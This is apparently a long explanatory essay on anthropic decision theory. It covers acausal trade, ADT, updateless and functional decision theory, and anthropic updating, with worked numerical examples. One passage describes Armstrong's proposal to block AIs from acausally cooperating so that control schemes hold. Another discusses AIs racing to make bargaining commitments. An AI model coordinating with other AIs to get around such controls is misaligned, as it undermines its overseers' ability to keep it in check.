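It may not hold if one of the possible worlds contains a huge number of copies. Suppose a machine creates a million identical women with a probability of 0.1%, and otherwise creates just one. Under SSA, a woman it creates should think there is a 0.1% chance that she has company. Under SIA, the chance is about 99.9%. If the outsider's probability for the crowded world falls tenfold, to 0.01%, the chance under SSA also falls tenfold, but under SIA it falls only to 99%. A woman who uses SIA will therefore hardly reduce her gifts, and neither will the others if they exist.

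ADT's two kinds of selfish agent act differently here, as they did with the Presumptuous Philosopher's ticket. The physically selfish woman acts in line with SIA, while the psychologically selfish woman cuts back, in line with SSA. Armstrong's remark holds for two agents in two rooms, but the choice matters a great deal for anyone who hopes to trade with vast numbers of copies.

### When one side is less likely to exist

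Armstrong's two agents are equally likely to exist. If their chances differ, a deal that looks even-handed can leave one of them worse off. Suppose Ada exists with probability 0.9 and Bruno with probability 0.3, independently, and both face the cost curve above. Under one rule in *Acausal Trade*, each agent maximises the sum of both utilities, counting each utility only if its holder exists. Each then helps the other until the marginal cost equals the other's chance of existing.

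Ada therefore gives 0.3 and loses 0.045 by doing so, while Bruno gives 0.9 and loses 0.405. Each expects to receive 0.27, so compared with not trading, Ada gains 0.225 and Bruno loses 0.135. Under this rule, the agent less likely to exist gains from trading only if its probability of existing is more than half the other's.

Armstrong expects some agents to treat no trade as the default and join only if they gain by it. This makes the double decrease worse, because agents in Bruno's position drop out instead of giving a little less. Bruno could stay in on different terms. If he gave 0.5 instead of 0.9 and Ada still gave 0.3, he would gain 0.145 and she would gain 0.105. But each would have to arrive at those terms alone, out of the many they could choose.

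### Agents nobody expects

So far each agent has known what its counterpart wants and how likely that counterpart is to exist. In practice an agent would have to estimate both from general facts, such as how often life evolves and what evolved creatures tend to value, perhaps with the help of simulations. An unusual agent has no way to tell the others that it exists and that they should give it more.

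Armstrong thinks that such an agent will get less out of acausal trade but also has less reason to take part. He imagines that all humans share a goal and are about to put one person in charge of pursuing it. By coincidence, they choose someone whose decisions have no connection with the way other humans decide. Distant agents know only what humans are generally like, so this person can refuse to give them anything without affecting what they give to humanity. Humans can't plan to exploit this loophole, though, because distant agents could expect them to choose such a person deliberately.

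An agent's own existence is evidence about how common its type is, but its potential trading partners don't have that evidence. The agent may identify ideal partners and then realise that they would consider agents like it too rare to be worth trading with.

Rarity is less of a problem if all the agents agree on how rare a type is. In another of Treutlein's examples, they all believe that three quarters of them are of one type and a quarter of another. Trade raises the expected utility of the common type from 0.75 to about 0.92 and that of the rare type from 0.25 to about 0.39. In proportion, the rare type gains more than twice as much. Its members do well because the others know roughly how many of them there are. Armstrong's unusual agent is worse off because nobody has thought of it. He thinks there might be no acausal trade at all if every agent were that unusual and they all wanted different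 things.

### Goals that are hard to trade

Some goals suit trade better than others. Armstrong's ideal case is a deal between an agent that wants staples and one that wants green objects. Both can make green staples while giving up almost nothing. An agent that wants blue objects could make a similar deal with the agent that wants staples, but not with the one that wants green objects. Simple and widely shared goals are also easier to trade, since others are more likely to work out that someone has them.

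A goal that works like total utilitarianism is easy to serve from a distance, because an extra happy person or staple always counts. For such a goal, having one agent certainly serve it is also as good as a one in a thousand chance that a thousand agents do. Goals that work like average utilitarianism are almost impossible to trade, since extra copies of what an agent values can make matters worse. The goal of having a variety of flourishing people is somewhere in between, because distant partners may duplicate people who already exist elsewhere.

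Some goals cannot be served from another universe. Armstrong's example is an agent that wants a network in which every node knows the name of every other node. Someone in contact with the network could add nodes to it, but someone in another universe could only build a second network, whose nodes would not know the names in the first.

Treutlein assumes in his main results that an agent's utility is the sum of separate contributions from each universe. He notes that this excludes people who care about average happiness across all universes, and people who value more of some good less when other universes already have plenty of it. His estimates of the gains from trade therefore apply to the goals that Armstrong considers easiest to trade.

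### Fairness, threats and splinter groups

When agents have different ideas of fairness, Armstrong expects those who will accept the widest range of terms to belong to the largest networks but gain less from each partner.

Directly opposed goals raise the possibility of extortion. An agent that wants more green objects and one that wants fewer may each prefer the other to do nothing. Each can offer only to refrain from doing harm, which is hard to distinguish from a threat. Armstrong thinks this is a risk only for agents whose utility a distant agent could lower. Nobody in another universe can destroy Ada's statues, and if she only counts statues, nothing built there can make things worse for her. Someone who cares about suffering everywhere is exposed, because a distant agent could create more of it.

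If threats do count, an agent can lose by taking part. Treutlein gives an example with two players who would each get 3 by ignoring each other. If both first choose the threat that would most improve their bargaining position, the Nash solution gives one of them 5.5 and the other 2.75. Even this outcome is a dependency equilibrium. Still, Treutlein doubts that threats should matter much between agents who cannot communicate, because they never make an explicit threat and it seems reasonable for a rational agent to refuse to give in to coercion.

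A network can also break up because some members have little to offer. In one of Treutlein's three-player examples, the third player benefits greatly from the other two but can do little for them. The Nash solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third about 5.67. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have a reason to exclude the third. Treutlein considers this a serious problem for this kind of cooperation, since every agent would then have to guess which group it belongs to. Armstrong was unsure whether agents would join several networks or find it best to belong to just one.

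### The next room and the next universe

Designers might also build AIs that don't trade. *Acausal trade barriers* describes a way to do this, because some of Armstrong's ideas for controlling AIs require them not to cooperate with one another. Roughly, he proposed giving an AI a goal that counts only the difference that switching it on makes. Agents in other universes can't tell whether it was switched on and would treat it the same either way, so it has nothing to gain by trading with them.

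Armstrong then wondered whether he had damaged acausal trade for everyone else. If agents expect fewer traders, those who remain will also give less. One reader thought that the effect would be small because hardly anyone is trading this way yet, and that a better understanding of how other agents might behave could even increase trade.

Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, explains that the proposal works if the counterpart is in the next universe but fails if it is in the next room, where the two will meet later. He calls trade with no later meeting "fully" acausal. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the underlying phenomenon is the same in both cases and only the circumstances differ, and suggested calling the next-room case "pre-causal acausal trade".

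Kokotajlo is right that an agent can use the same reasoning in both cases while it decides, but the circumstances matter a good deal to an agent that doesn't know whether its counterpart exists. The women who exchange gifts are in adjacent rooms. If someone later opens the doors, a woman who kept her money may have to face one who paid. If that meeting might have consequences for her, even a causal decision theorist has a reason to pay. Fully acausal traders never find out whether anyone was there. Armstrong's model also has rooms, but it is fully acausal because the agents in them never interact.

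By this standard, the only detailed example of acausal trade that Armstrong knew of doesn't qualify. In a story by the blogger Scott Alexander, a new AI realises it is probably not the first in the universe. It tries to surrender by simulating how an older AI would respond. Armstrong points out that the two expect to meet, so the new AI is predicting a future causal interaction, although it uses much the same methods as an acausal trader.

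### Practical problems or theoretical ones?

Armstrong began the 2017 series expecting subtle theoretical questions but concluded that most of the difficulties were practical. Traders have to guess which other agents exist, what they want and what they consider fair, and each mistake makes the network smaller.

This conclusion partly reflects the theoretical problems he set aside at the start: infinite worlds, comparisons between different agents' utilities, and deals made before anyone existed. How to divide the gains is also as much a theoretical question as a practical one. Treutlein, who does take up bargaining, ends with open theoretical questions about what agents would do without a deal and which groups would hold together.

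Armstrong thought that a lot of acausal trade might happen despite the obstacles, because the number of possible agents could be absurdly high. In his model, large numbers can make up for small probabilities because an agent loses almost nothing by making its first gift to each new counterpart, however many others it is already helping. Suppose instead that the loss from each additional gift rises with the total the agent gives to everyone, so that it loses Y²/2 by giving away a total of Y. Its n counterparts also divide their gifts among n others, so it expects to receive n × q × Y/n = qY. The best total to give is q, and the expected gain is q²/2, the same as with a single counterpart. Adding counterparts therefore doesn't increase the expected gain unless a single action can serve many of them at once.

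## The updateless view: choose a policy from the prior

ADT sets aside only anthropic evidence, while an updateless agent chooses its plan using its prior, whatever it has observed. It uses its observations only to determine which part of the plan to carry out.

### The output of an algorithm

Wei Dai described the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, before it had a name. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009, about five months after Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging, a case about paying a bet one has already lost.

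Dai asks readers to imagine being S, the decision algorithm of an AI. S has access to its own source code. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Every program that runs S on X then gets Y, and so does any program that runs a differently written algorithm whose outputs always match those of S. Dai treats the physical universe as a program of this kind, so the choice of Y affects the world.

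S usually can't tell which program its universe is, so it has a list of candidates, a probability for each, and a utility for each way they could run. For each possible output, it estimates how all the programs would run and adds up the utilities, weighted by the probabilities. It then returns the output with the highest total.

The incubator problem needs two programs, one for heads and one for tails. S runs once in the heads program and twice in the tails program, each time on the input "you are in a room and can buy a coupon for £x". With a prior of 1/2 for each program, a total utilitarian's expected gain from buying is 1 − 3x/2, the same as under ADT. S doesn't compute which of the women it is. As *Another attempt to explain UDT* puts it, "You're all your copies at once", until you learn something that tells them apart.

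S does not update in this procedure. It can ignore any program that doesn't run S on X or otherwise depend on S's answer to X, but it doesn't set that program's probability to zero or scale up the probabilities of the others.

An updateless agent can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and S states the probability of red before each draw. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Judged before any draws, the best plan is always to state the proportion of the remaining balls that are red. If the first ball is red, S's stated probability falls from 1/2 to 4/9, as an updating agent's would. S's prior hasn't changed, but its plan has one entry for "no balls drawn" and another for "one red ball drawn".

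Dai's first version chose one output at a time, which can fail when copies need to do different things. Suppose the two women in the incubator learn their room numbers and must each press a red or a blue button, and they win only if they press different ones. The woman in Room 1 can't tell which button is better without knowing what the woman in Room 2 will do, and vice versa. But they always win if both follow the plan "red in Room 1, blue in Room 2".

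Dai corrected this in 2010 by having the agent choose a whole policy, a mapping from every possible input to an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E).

The sum is over possible histories E. M(f, E) is how likely the agent thinks history E is if it follows f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest value and, when it receives X, returns f*(X). Since the choice of f* doesn't depend on X, the agent could make it once, before observing anything.

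The plan "blue in Room 1, red in Room 2" is just as good, so the women also have to break the tie in the same way. That is easy for copies running the same code but will be harder for Ada and Bruno.

### Beliefs and priorities

Puzzles about anthropic reasoning led Dai to UDT, and later in 2009 Dai applied it to the Presumptuous Philosopher. In Dai's version, the small universe has a trillion trillion observers and the large one has a trillion times as many. Physicists could find out which is real with a one-dollar experiment. If they skip it and wrongly assume that the universe is large, they will build a power plant that blows up and kills someone.

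An updateless agent keeps the prior of 1/2 for each universe. But its algorithm runs a trillion times as often in the large one, so a policy of skipping the experiment saves a trillion dollars there for every death in the small one. A total utilitarian should therefore skip it unless a life is worth more than about a trillion dollars.

Dai concluded that UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones, and saw three ways to respond. People with firm intuitions about what to believe could adjust their ethics to fit, and people with firm ethical intuitions could adjust their beliefs. The third response was to decide that beliefs and ethics shouldn't be tied so closely, and that the approach is a mistake. Dai had gone back and forth between the first two.

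It is also unclear what the prior measures. Dai suggests that a general decision theory should allow for the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure physically exists. If that is true, all the worlds are real, so the prior's weights could only express how much the agent cares about what happens in each world, not how likely that world is to be real.

Being updateless also changes how an agent deals with sceptical worries. Some cosmological theories imply that most observers with experiences like ours are Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of disorder and last only a moment. An agent that updates has to ask how likely it is to be one. An updateless agent regards itself as all the instances of its algorithm, including any in Boltzmann brains. It plans mostly for the instances that aren't in Boltzmann brains, because a decision has little effect in a brain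 that is about to dissolve.

### What depends on a decision

Dai assumed that S has a "mathematical intuition" for how other programs would behave if S returned a given output, but didn't explain how it would work. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes more precisely what this intuition has to track.

Subjunctive dependence holds between two systems that compute the same function. If a calculator on Earth shows that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, a working calculator built by aliens across the universe will give the same answer, although neither affects the other. Two calculators that merely happen to be the same color don't have their colors linked in this way. If one in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo. When an FDT agent imagines its decision function having a different output, it imagines changes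 only in the things that depend on that output.

This makes FDT stricter than EDT about which correlations count. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer. Under standard EDT, a person should abstain because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, since the lesion doesn't compute her decision. But she leaves the thousand dollars in Lewis's two rooms when the other person is her exact copy, because the copy computes the same decision she does.

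Ada should therefore count on Bruno only if his choice comes from the same reasoning as hers. Evidence about him is not enough, even if traders tend to exist in the same kinds of universe as other traders. Yudkowsky and Soares think two species could share reasoning in this way by independently discovering and adopting the same decision theory, as they might both discover arithmetic.

FDT also treats observations differently from CDT and EDT, whose followers condition their beliefs on what they observe and then choose. An FDT agent leaves its model as it is and changes which output it imagines altering. After observing x, it chooses the act a that maximises

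E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here V is utility, P is the agent's probability distribution and G is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" means the agent sets the function's output on x to a and follows the consequences through the graph. The formula compares single acts. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that compares policies, which makes a difference in some problems with several agents.

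The agent needs to be given G. A function has only one possible output for a given input, so considering any other output means imagining something mathematically impossible, and there is no satisfactory theory of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out these dependencies from observation perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They have said what Dai's mathematical intuition needs to supply, but nobody knows how to build one.

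### Psy-Kosh's ten people

In 2009 Yudkowsky devised a case in which updating seems to lead an agent to the wrong choice. A coin toss decides how 20 copies of you are split between green and red rooms. Heads puts 18 in green rooms and two in red, and tails does the reverse. The copies in green rooms can agree to a deal that pays $1 to everyone in a green room and takes $3 from everyone in a red one. You care about all the copies equally.

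A copy who wakes up in a green room and updates is 90% confident of heads. She values the deal at 0.9 × (18 − 6) + 0.1 × (2 − 54) = $5.60, so she accepts it. But before the experiment, the deal's expected value was 1/2 × 12 + 1/2 × (−52) = −$20, so you would have wanted all your copies to refuse. Yudkowsky took this as an argument that agents should not update on anthropic evidence.

A commenter called Psy-Kosh replied that the copying was irrelevant. Twenty ordinary people could each draw a marble from a bucket that contains either 18 green and two red or the reverse, and those with green marbles would face the same choice, so if updating causes the problem, ordinary updating causes it too.

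*Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates this with ten people who want to raise money for a charity. They go into separate rooms, and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a "decider". If it lands tails, nine of them do. Each person learns only whether she is a decider. The deciders then say "yea" or "nay", and the charity gets nothing if they disagree.

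| What every decider says | Heads, one decider | Tails, nine deciders | Expected donation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yea | $100 | $1,000 | $550 |
| Nay | $700 | $700 | $700 |

Beforehand, all ten would agree to say "nay". If one of them then learns that she is a decider, her probability of tails rises to 90%, because she is nine times as likely to be a decider after tails as after heads. "Yea" now seems worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, so she changes her mind. Every other decider does the same, and the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700.

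Under UDT, she never changes her mind. The policy "say yea if you are a decider" leads to $100 in one world and $1,000 in the other, and each world keeps its prior weight of 1/2. An FDT agent reaches the same answer. Either agent can agree that tails is 90% likely and would bet her own money on it, but she doesn't use that probability to choose between "yea" and "nay".

According to the post, this isn't a full solution, because anyone who says that UDT requires "nay" must also find the mistake in the calculation that gives $910. In a variant from the comments, each decider has a rock in her room, and a visitor opens one door at random and makes the decision alone. If she finds a rock, "yea" really is worth $910. If she doesn't, "yea" is worth only $190, and she should say "nay", which is worth $700. Both outcomes are equally likely, so her plan is worth 1/2 × $910 + 1/2 × $700 = $805 beforehand.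 UDT therefore recommends following the evidence here.

The visitor does well because, if the coin fell heads, she will usually open a door with no rock behind it and collect the $700. The deciders lack this advantage because heads always produces one decider, and that decider will say "yea" if that is the deciders' policy. Unlike the visitor's evidence, theirs doesn't affect whether anyone says "yea", only who says it.

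The conflict also depends on what the deciders want. If each decider keeps the money herself, "yea" is worth 1/2 × 1/10 × $100 + 1/2 × 9/10 × $1,000 = $455 to each of the ten beforehand, and "nay" is worth $350. They would all plan to say "yea", and would still prefer it after learning that they are deciders.

An agent who updates and acts on the result need not be inconsistent over time, though defenders of UDT often say she is. She can foresee what she will later choose and plan around it, which philosophers call sophisticated choice, so she never makes a plan she won't keep. But this may leave her worse off. In the charity case, the ten people would give up as much as $150 of the donation to have their answers fixed at "nay" in advance. Dai objects that an agent who could rewrite her own decision theory would abandon sophisticated choice.

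That explains why she would want to be updateless before the toss, but not why she should stick to the plan afterwards if nothing binds her. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the reason comes from outside decision theory and is something like cooperating with one's past self. This seems fair, because the formula for EU(f) starts from the prior and gives no reason to do so to someone who feels no obligation to her past self.

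### ADT and UDT compared

| | ADT | UDT |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | An outsider's | The agent's prior |
| What the agent chooses | A decision, given how it is linked to others | A policy for every possible observation |
| Where links come from | Agents accept linkings that confirm themselves | Other computations depend logically on the agent's output |
| Main justification | Three principles for copies, practical benefits for other agents | Better results by the prior, and no need for commitments |
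| Selfish agents | Two kinds, with different prices | Someone must first restate their goals without the word "I" |
| Dividing the gains from trade | No rule | No rule |

Armstrong's description of ADT as the anthropic version of UDT fits the results. Neither theory requires a probability of being any particular observer, and both give the same coupon prices for agents with the same unselfish goals.

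A sceptic can accept part of ADT but has to accept or reject UDT as a whole. For example, someone can accept ADT's prices for total and average utilitarians but reject its prices for selfish agents, which depend on its third principle. An early complaint about UDT was that it is consistent by definition and provides little guidance on how to find the best policy.

UDT also has much wider scope than ADT. Armstrong accepts updating in general, and he holds that ADT respects the standard rules, because one can restate it with various starting probabilities and then update them in the usual way. He therefore has to separate anthropic evidence from the ordinary kind, and Psy-Kosh's problem shows how difficult that can be. An outsider who knows only the rules of the game gives tails a probability of 1/2, while an outsider who is following one particular person and learns that she is a decider gives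 it 9/10. Both probabilities are non-anthropic, because neither outsider uses the fact of his own existence.

ADT still recommends "nay", because the ten people could have committed in advance and the consistency principle applies. But Armstrong's general definition mentions only "non-anthropic probabilities" and doesn't specify which outsider to ask. UDT avoids the question by treating all evidence alike. The drawback is that an updateless agent must also stick to its prior in cases like counterfactual mugging, where many people who are happy to give up anthropic probabilities will think it is wasting money.

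Selfish goals cause trouble for UDT at an earlier stage. It assigns utilities to whole histories, and a history in which one woman wins a pound and another loses one doesn't specify which of them is "me". To compare the two kinds of selfishness, Armstrong replaced "me" with "Sleeping Beauty" in one woman's goals and "Snow White" in the other's. But then the women have different utility functions, so they are no longer simply two instances of one algorithm, and something else has to link their decisions.

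### Is acausal trade a special case of UDT?

For copies that share a goal, acausal trade is nearly the same as updateless choice, because a single policy covers all of them and they have nothing to bargain over.

Ada and Bruno have no shared goal to rank policies by. If Ada could choose for both of them, they would make only statues, and she would have four. But she chooses only her own policy, and she has to use M, her estimate of what will happen if she follows it, to predict how Bruno's output varies with hers. Her threshold for trading is 2/3, the same as under EDT. UDT adds, at most, a stricter test of whether they are linked.

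A comment on Dai's original post illustrates the difficulty with an example in which two people each design an AI. The AIs go through some challenges separately and then play a single prisoner's dilemma against each other, without seeing each other's code. Each designer receives her own AI's total score. If the designers would defect against each other, they should also want their AIs to defect, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise updateless algorithm.

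The commenter disliked exceptions and considered a simpler rule: do what your creator would have wanted if she had had time to write down the best output for every possible input. But AIs that follow this rule will also defect if their designers would. So both AIs can carry out excellent policies, chosen before they observed anything, and still end up with the worse result. Whether they cooperate depends on a link between their designers, which the AIs' updatelessness does not create.

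Even with a link, Ada and Bruno would have to choose the same terms, and unlike the women with the buttons, they care which option they choose.

Ada and Bruno would still face the bargaining problem if they chose a policy from behind a veil of ignorance, before either knew which goals were hers or his. An updateless agent's prior covers what the world is like, but the agent needs its utility function to evaluate policies. If Ada set aside her interest in statues, she and Bruno would have to agree on how to weigh statues against gardens.

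Agents can also trade acausally without being updateless. In the gift-giving version of the incubator, a selfish woman who updates and follows EDT still pays to benefit a possible counterpart. So acausal trade isn't a special case of UDT. Updateless agents may be well suited to it, but only if their decisions are linked and they can settle on terms.

### Bargaining from a bad prior

By 2023, Dai thought UDT had made decision theory more puzzling than ever. UDT assumes that an agent has its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, so how it is linked to other agents is a well-defined mathematical question. Humans have neither, and it is unclear how they should reason about such links. Dai knew of no definitive solution to this or several other problems, and had mostly stopped working on decision theory.

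Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness can make bargaining worse. Suppose two agents can each insist on their own terms or yield. If only one insists, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both yield, they get 2 each, and if both insist, they get nothing. If one agent waits to see what the other does and yields if the other insists, a counterpart who knows this will insist, leaving the agent that waited with 1.

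It may therefore prefer to commit to insisting. If its prior gives an 80% chance that the other agent will yield to such a commitment, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. But if the other agent has the same prior and reasons the same way, both commit and both get nothing.

Soto thinks agents may be tempted to make these commitments very early. Just by thinking about how the other will respond, an agent could learn that the other is going to insist, and if it then yields, it might wish it had committed sooner. The agents could therefore race to commit while they know least. FDT doesn't prevent this, since an FDT agent also starts from a prior about how its decisions affect others, and that prior may favour committing at once.

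Yudkowsky replied that this misdescribes updatelessness. An updateless agent should never need to remain ignorant to keep its decisions consistent, because its policy determines how it will react to whatever it learns, and it can always plan not to react.

Soto agreed but thought the problem remained, because the agent still has to decide from its prior whether its actions should depend on what it learns about the other agent. Letting them depend on it will sometimes help the agent respond well and sometimes get it exploited, and no rule gives the right answer for every prior. Soto seems to be right. In the example, "insist, whatever I learn" is the best policy by both agents' priors, so they will get nothing even if they later learn everything about each other.

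One reader suggested a policy of punishing bullies by insisting more than a third of the time when the other agent has committed itself to insisting. The bully then expects less than the 2 it would have got if both had yielded. This resembles Yudkowsky's proposal for dealing with agents who have different ideas of fairness, and it should deter a bully who foresees it. Soto worried that the other agent might commit itself to punishing any idea of fairness too far from its own.

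Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As an AI improves, it gets better at beating a human at Go but not at beating a copy of itself, and bargaining may be more like playing the copy. Better reasoners can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more for themselves. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent AIs would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or could all trade acausally from behind roughly the same veil of ignorance.

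Another reader proposed a compromise, in which an agent is updateless about what it observes but updates on the results of its own calculations. Such an agent would never have a reason to stop thinking, so it wouldn't rush into commitments. The reader was willing to accept that it would lose out in bets on mathematical facts, such as a digit of pi, if the other party rewards agents for how they would have acted had the digit been different. Soto answered that the compromise works only if other agents adopt it too, and that some may make commitments before they adopt it.

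## The updating view: keep the probability and act on it

On the updating view, an agent that finds itself in a room has learned something about the world, so it should revise its probabilities and take the act that looks best by them. An updateless agent may think it 90% likely that a coin fell tails and still give tails only its prior weight of 1/2 when it chooses, which on this view wastes information. Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues for updating, combining EDT with SIA or with a version of SSA whose reference class includes every observer at every moment.

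His opponents hold what he calls pragmatism about anthropics. They think an updating rule is worth having only if acting on it leads to choices that meet the usual standards of decision theory, and that nothing else favours one rule over another. They object that an altruist who combines EDT with SIA counts her copies twice and can accept bets that together are certain to lose money.

### Beliefs about how the world is

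DiGiovanni replies that these complaints apply only to agents who follow EDT and care about their copies. If the complaints were reasons to change one's beliefs, Beauty's opinion about the coin would have to depend on her opinion about Lewis's thousand dollars. If she agreed with Lewis in the morning and Leslie changed her mind in the afternoon, she would have to lower her probability of tails from 2/3 to 1/2, although she had learned nothing about the coin. If she then stopped caring about her copies, she would have to raise it again. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject on which beliefs should change in this way.

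The Three Awakenings game, from Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015), gives a separate reason not to judge beliefs by their results. ("De se" beliefs are beliefs about oneself and one's place in the world.) The game involves no coin. Researchers wake Beauty on three days, erase her memory each time, and ask her to press Left or Right. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it every day.

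Suppose she follows CDT and is sure that she does the same thing on the other two days. If she presses Left on both, pressing Right today raises her total from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on both, pressing Right today raises it from $0 to $100. She therefore presses Right every day and ends up with $100, when she could have had $200 by always pressing Left. Everyone agrees that each day has a probability of 1/3, so the loss does not come from her beliefs.

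Conitzer then adds a biased coin, which gives Beauty a 99% chance of playing this game and a 1% chance of getting $100 each time she presses Left. If she mixes up the two percentages, she will press Left every day and earn $201 on average instead of $99. Her belief is still wrong, like that of a gambler who happens to win after betting on red because he thinks it comes up two thirds of the time.

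DiGiovanni also argues for SIA and SSA directly. To update on "I observe x", an agent needs to know how probable that evidence is in each possible world. He breaks this probability into two factors:

P(I observe x | world) = P(I exist | world) × (share of the world's observers who observe x).

The second factor assumes that if the agent exists, she is equally likely to be any of the observers in that world. This makes sense if "I" refers to a first-person perspective that could have been anyone's. The first factor is odder, because it is hard to say how likely one was to exist. DiGiovanni sees two natural answers. If the agent was bound to exist in any world with suitable conditions, the result is SSA. If her chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers, the product of the two factors is proportional to the number of observers who observe x, which gives SIA.

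In the incubator, everyone in either world has the same evidence, so the share is 1 in both. The probability of heads therefore stays at 1/2 on the first answer and falls to 1/3 on the second. DiGiovanni finds SSA slightly more compelling on these grounds. He also has some sympathy for people who think that "I" names a particular person who could not have been anyone else. They would rule out the worlds in which nobody has their evidence and otherwise keep their probabilities unchanged. But he wants them to defend this as a view about evidence, without appealing to losing bets.

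This is a better argument for having anthropic probabilities than for having any particular ones. Two people could accept the derivation and still disagree about the coin because they disagree about how likely they were to exist, and it is unclear what could settle that. But people often disagree about priors without concluding that they should abandon priors altogether. DiGiovanni points out that pragmatists accept simplicity as a reason to prefer one prior to another, and he sees no principled reason to ignore such considerations when choosing a rule for updating.

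### Committing in advance, and acting without a commitment

The updating view can seem to give two answers to one question. In Psy-Kosh's charity case, all ten people would plan to say "nay", but anyone who learned she was a decider and updated on this would prefer "yea".

On DiGiovanni's account, there is no inconsistency. EDT ranks only available acts. Before the toss, these may include binding oneself to say "nay", which is the right act at that point. Someone who has bound herself can no longer say "yea", however attractive it would have looked. Someone who never had the chance to bind herself should say "yea", because if the coin fell tails, there is no heads world for her to benefit.

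If an updater foresees the problem and can commit herself, this answers the charge that she will predictably do badly. If nobody warns the ten people, they still raise $150 less on average than they could have. DiGiovanni doesn't think this shows any of them chose wrongly. He admits he can't refute someone who takes it as a basic principle that choices should be the best ones according to the prior, but he sees no reason to choose from a point of view one no longer has.

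Refusing to update can also lose people money. In a case from DiGiovanni's appendix, ten people wait in separate cubicles while God picks one of them at random and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, only that person gets a red jacket; if tails, all ten do. Suppose all ten are selfish, and anyone in a red jacket can accept a deal that pays her $5 if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. Beforehand, each person has a 5% chance of winning $5 and a 50% chance of losing $1, so the deal's expected value is −25 cents.

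A woman who is in red might refuse to update because somebody was going to be in red anyway. If she follows EDT, she then assigns heads a probability of 1/2, values the deal at $2 and accepts. If she updates, she assigns heads a probability of only 1/11, since she was ten times as likely to get a jacket after tails as after heads. She then values the deal at about −45 cents and refuses, as all ten would have wanted. UDT also avoids the mistake, so the case counts against combining EDT with a refusal to update, but not against UDT.

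Wei Dai raised a different worry in the comments. Many agents will be able to rewrite themselves, and DiGiovanni agrees that they should then stop updating on what they learn later. Almost every agent in the universe may therefore end up not updating, which would be strange if updating were correct. DiGiovanni didn't find this strange, because those agents had predecessors who bound them not to update, and he had none. He added that an agent who binds herself should use the prior she has at that moment, which reflects everything she has learned so far.

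Dai then asked what was special about that moment. Suppose someone resolves today to use today's prior if she ever decides to become updateless. When the time comes, she could just as well use the prior she had at fifteen, since she would have made the same resolution then if she had known about the subject. DiGiovanni replied that this would correct a mistake only from her fifteen-year-old self's point of view, which she no longer holds. Dai's underlying point was that humans can't look up which prior to use, because they don't run a well-defined decision theory. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have been able to lock in their views.

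### The absent-minded driver

An updater who has made no commitment doesn't always depart from the best plan. Whether she does depends on the combination of probabilities and decision theory she uses, as a well-known problem from game theory shows.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he can spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

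If he can't randomise, he can plan either to exit at every junction, which gives him 0, or never to exit, which gives him 1, so he plans to keep driving. But when he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2. He now wants to change his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach a junction.

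He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest when p is 2/3. It is then worth 4/3, compared with 5/4 for tossing a fair coin at each junction.

Suppose he adopts this plan and comes to a junction. He always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three. As a thirder, he therefore assigns a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first. If he follows CDT, he assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, whatever he does at this one.

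| Act | Value at the first junction (3/5) | Value at the second junction (2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

Both acts are worth 8/5, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. This is higher than the plan's value of 4/3 because a thirder gives double weight to drives on which he reaches both junctions, and only those drives are worth anything.

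The result depends on what the driver assumes about his behaviour at other junctions. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who expects to apply any new rule at later junctions too. With the same probability of 3/5, he would want to continue with probability only 1/3. The only plan he could stick to is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein found both ways of reasoning intuitively appealing, but didn't think either was always valid.

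### Thirding with CDT, double halving with EDT

The driver used generalised thirding, which is SIA applied to problems like this. Under this rule, the probability of being at a particular point is the expected number of visits to that point divided by the expected number of visits to all points that look the same.

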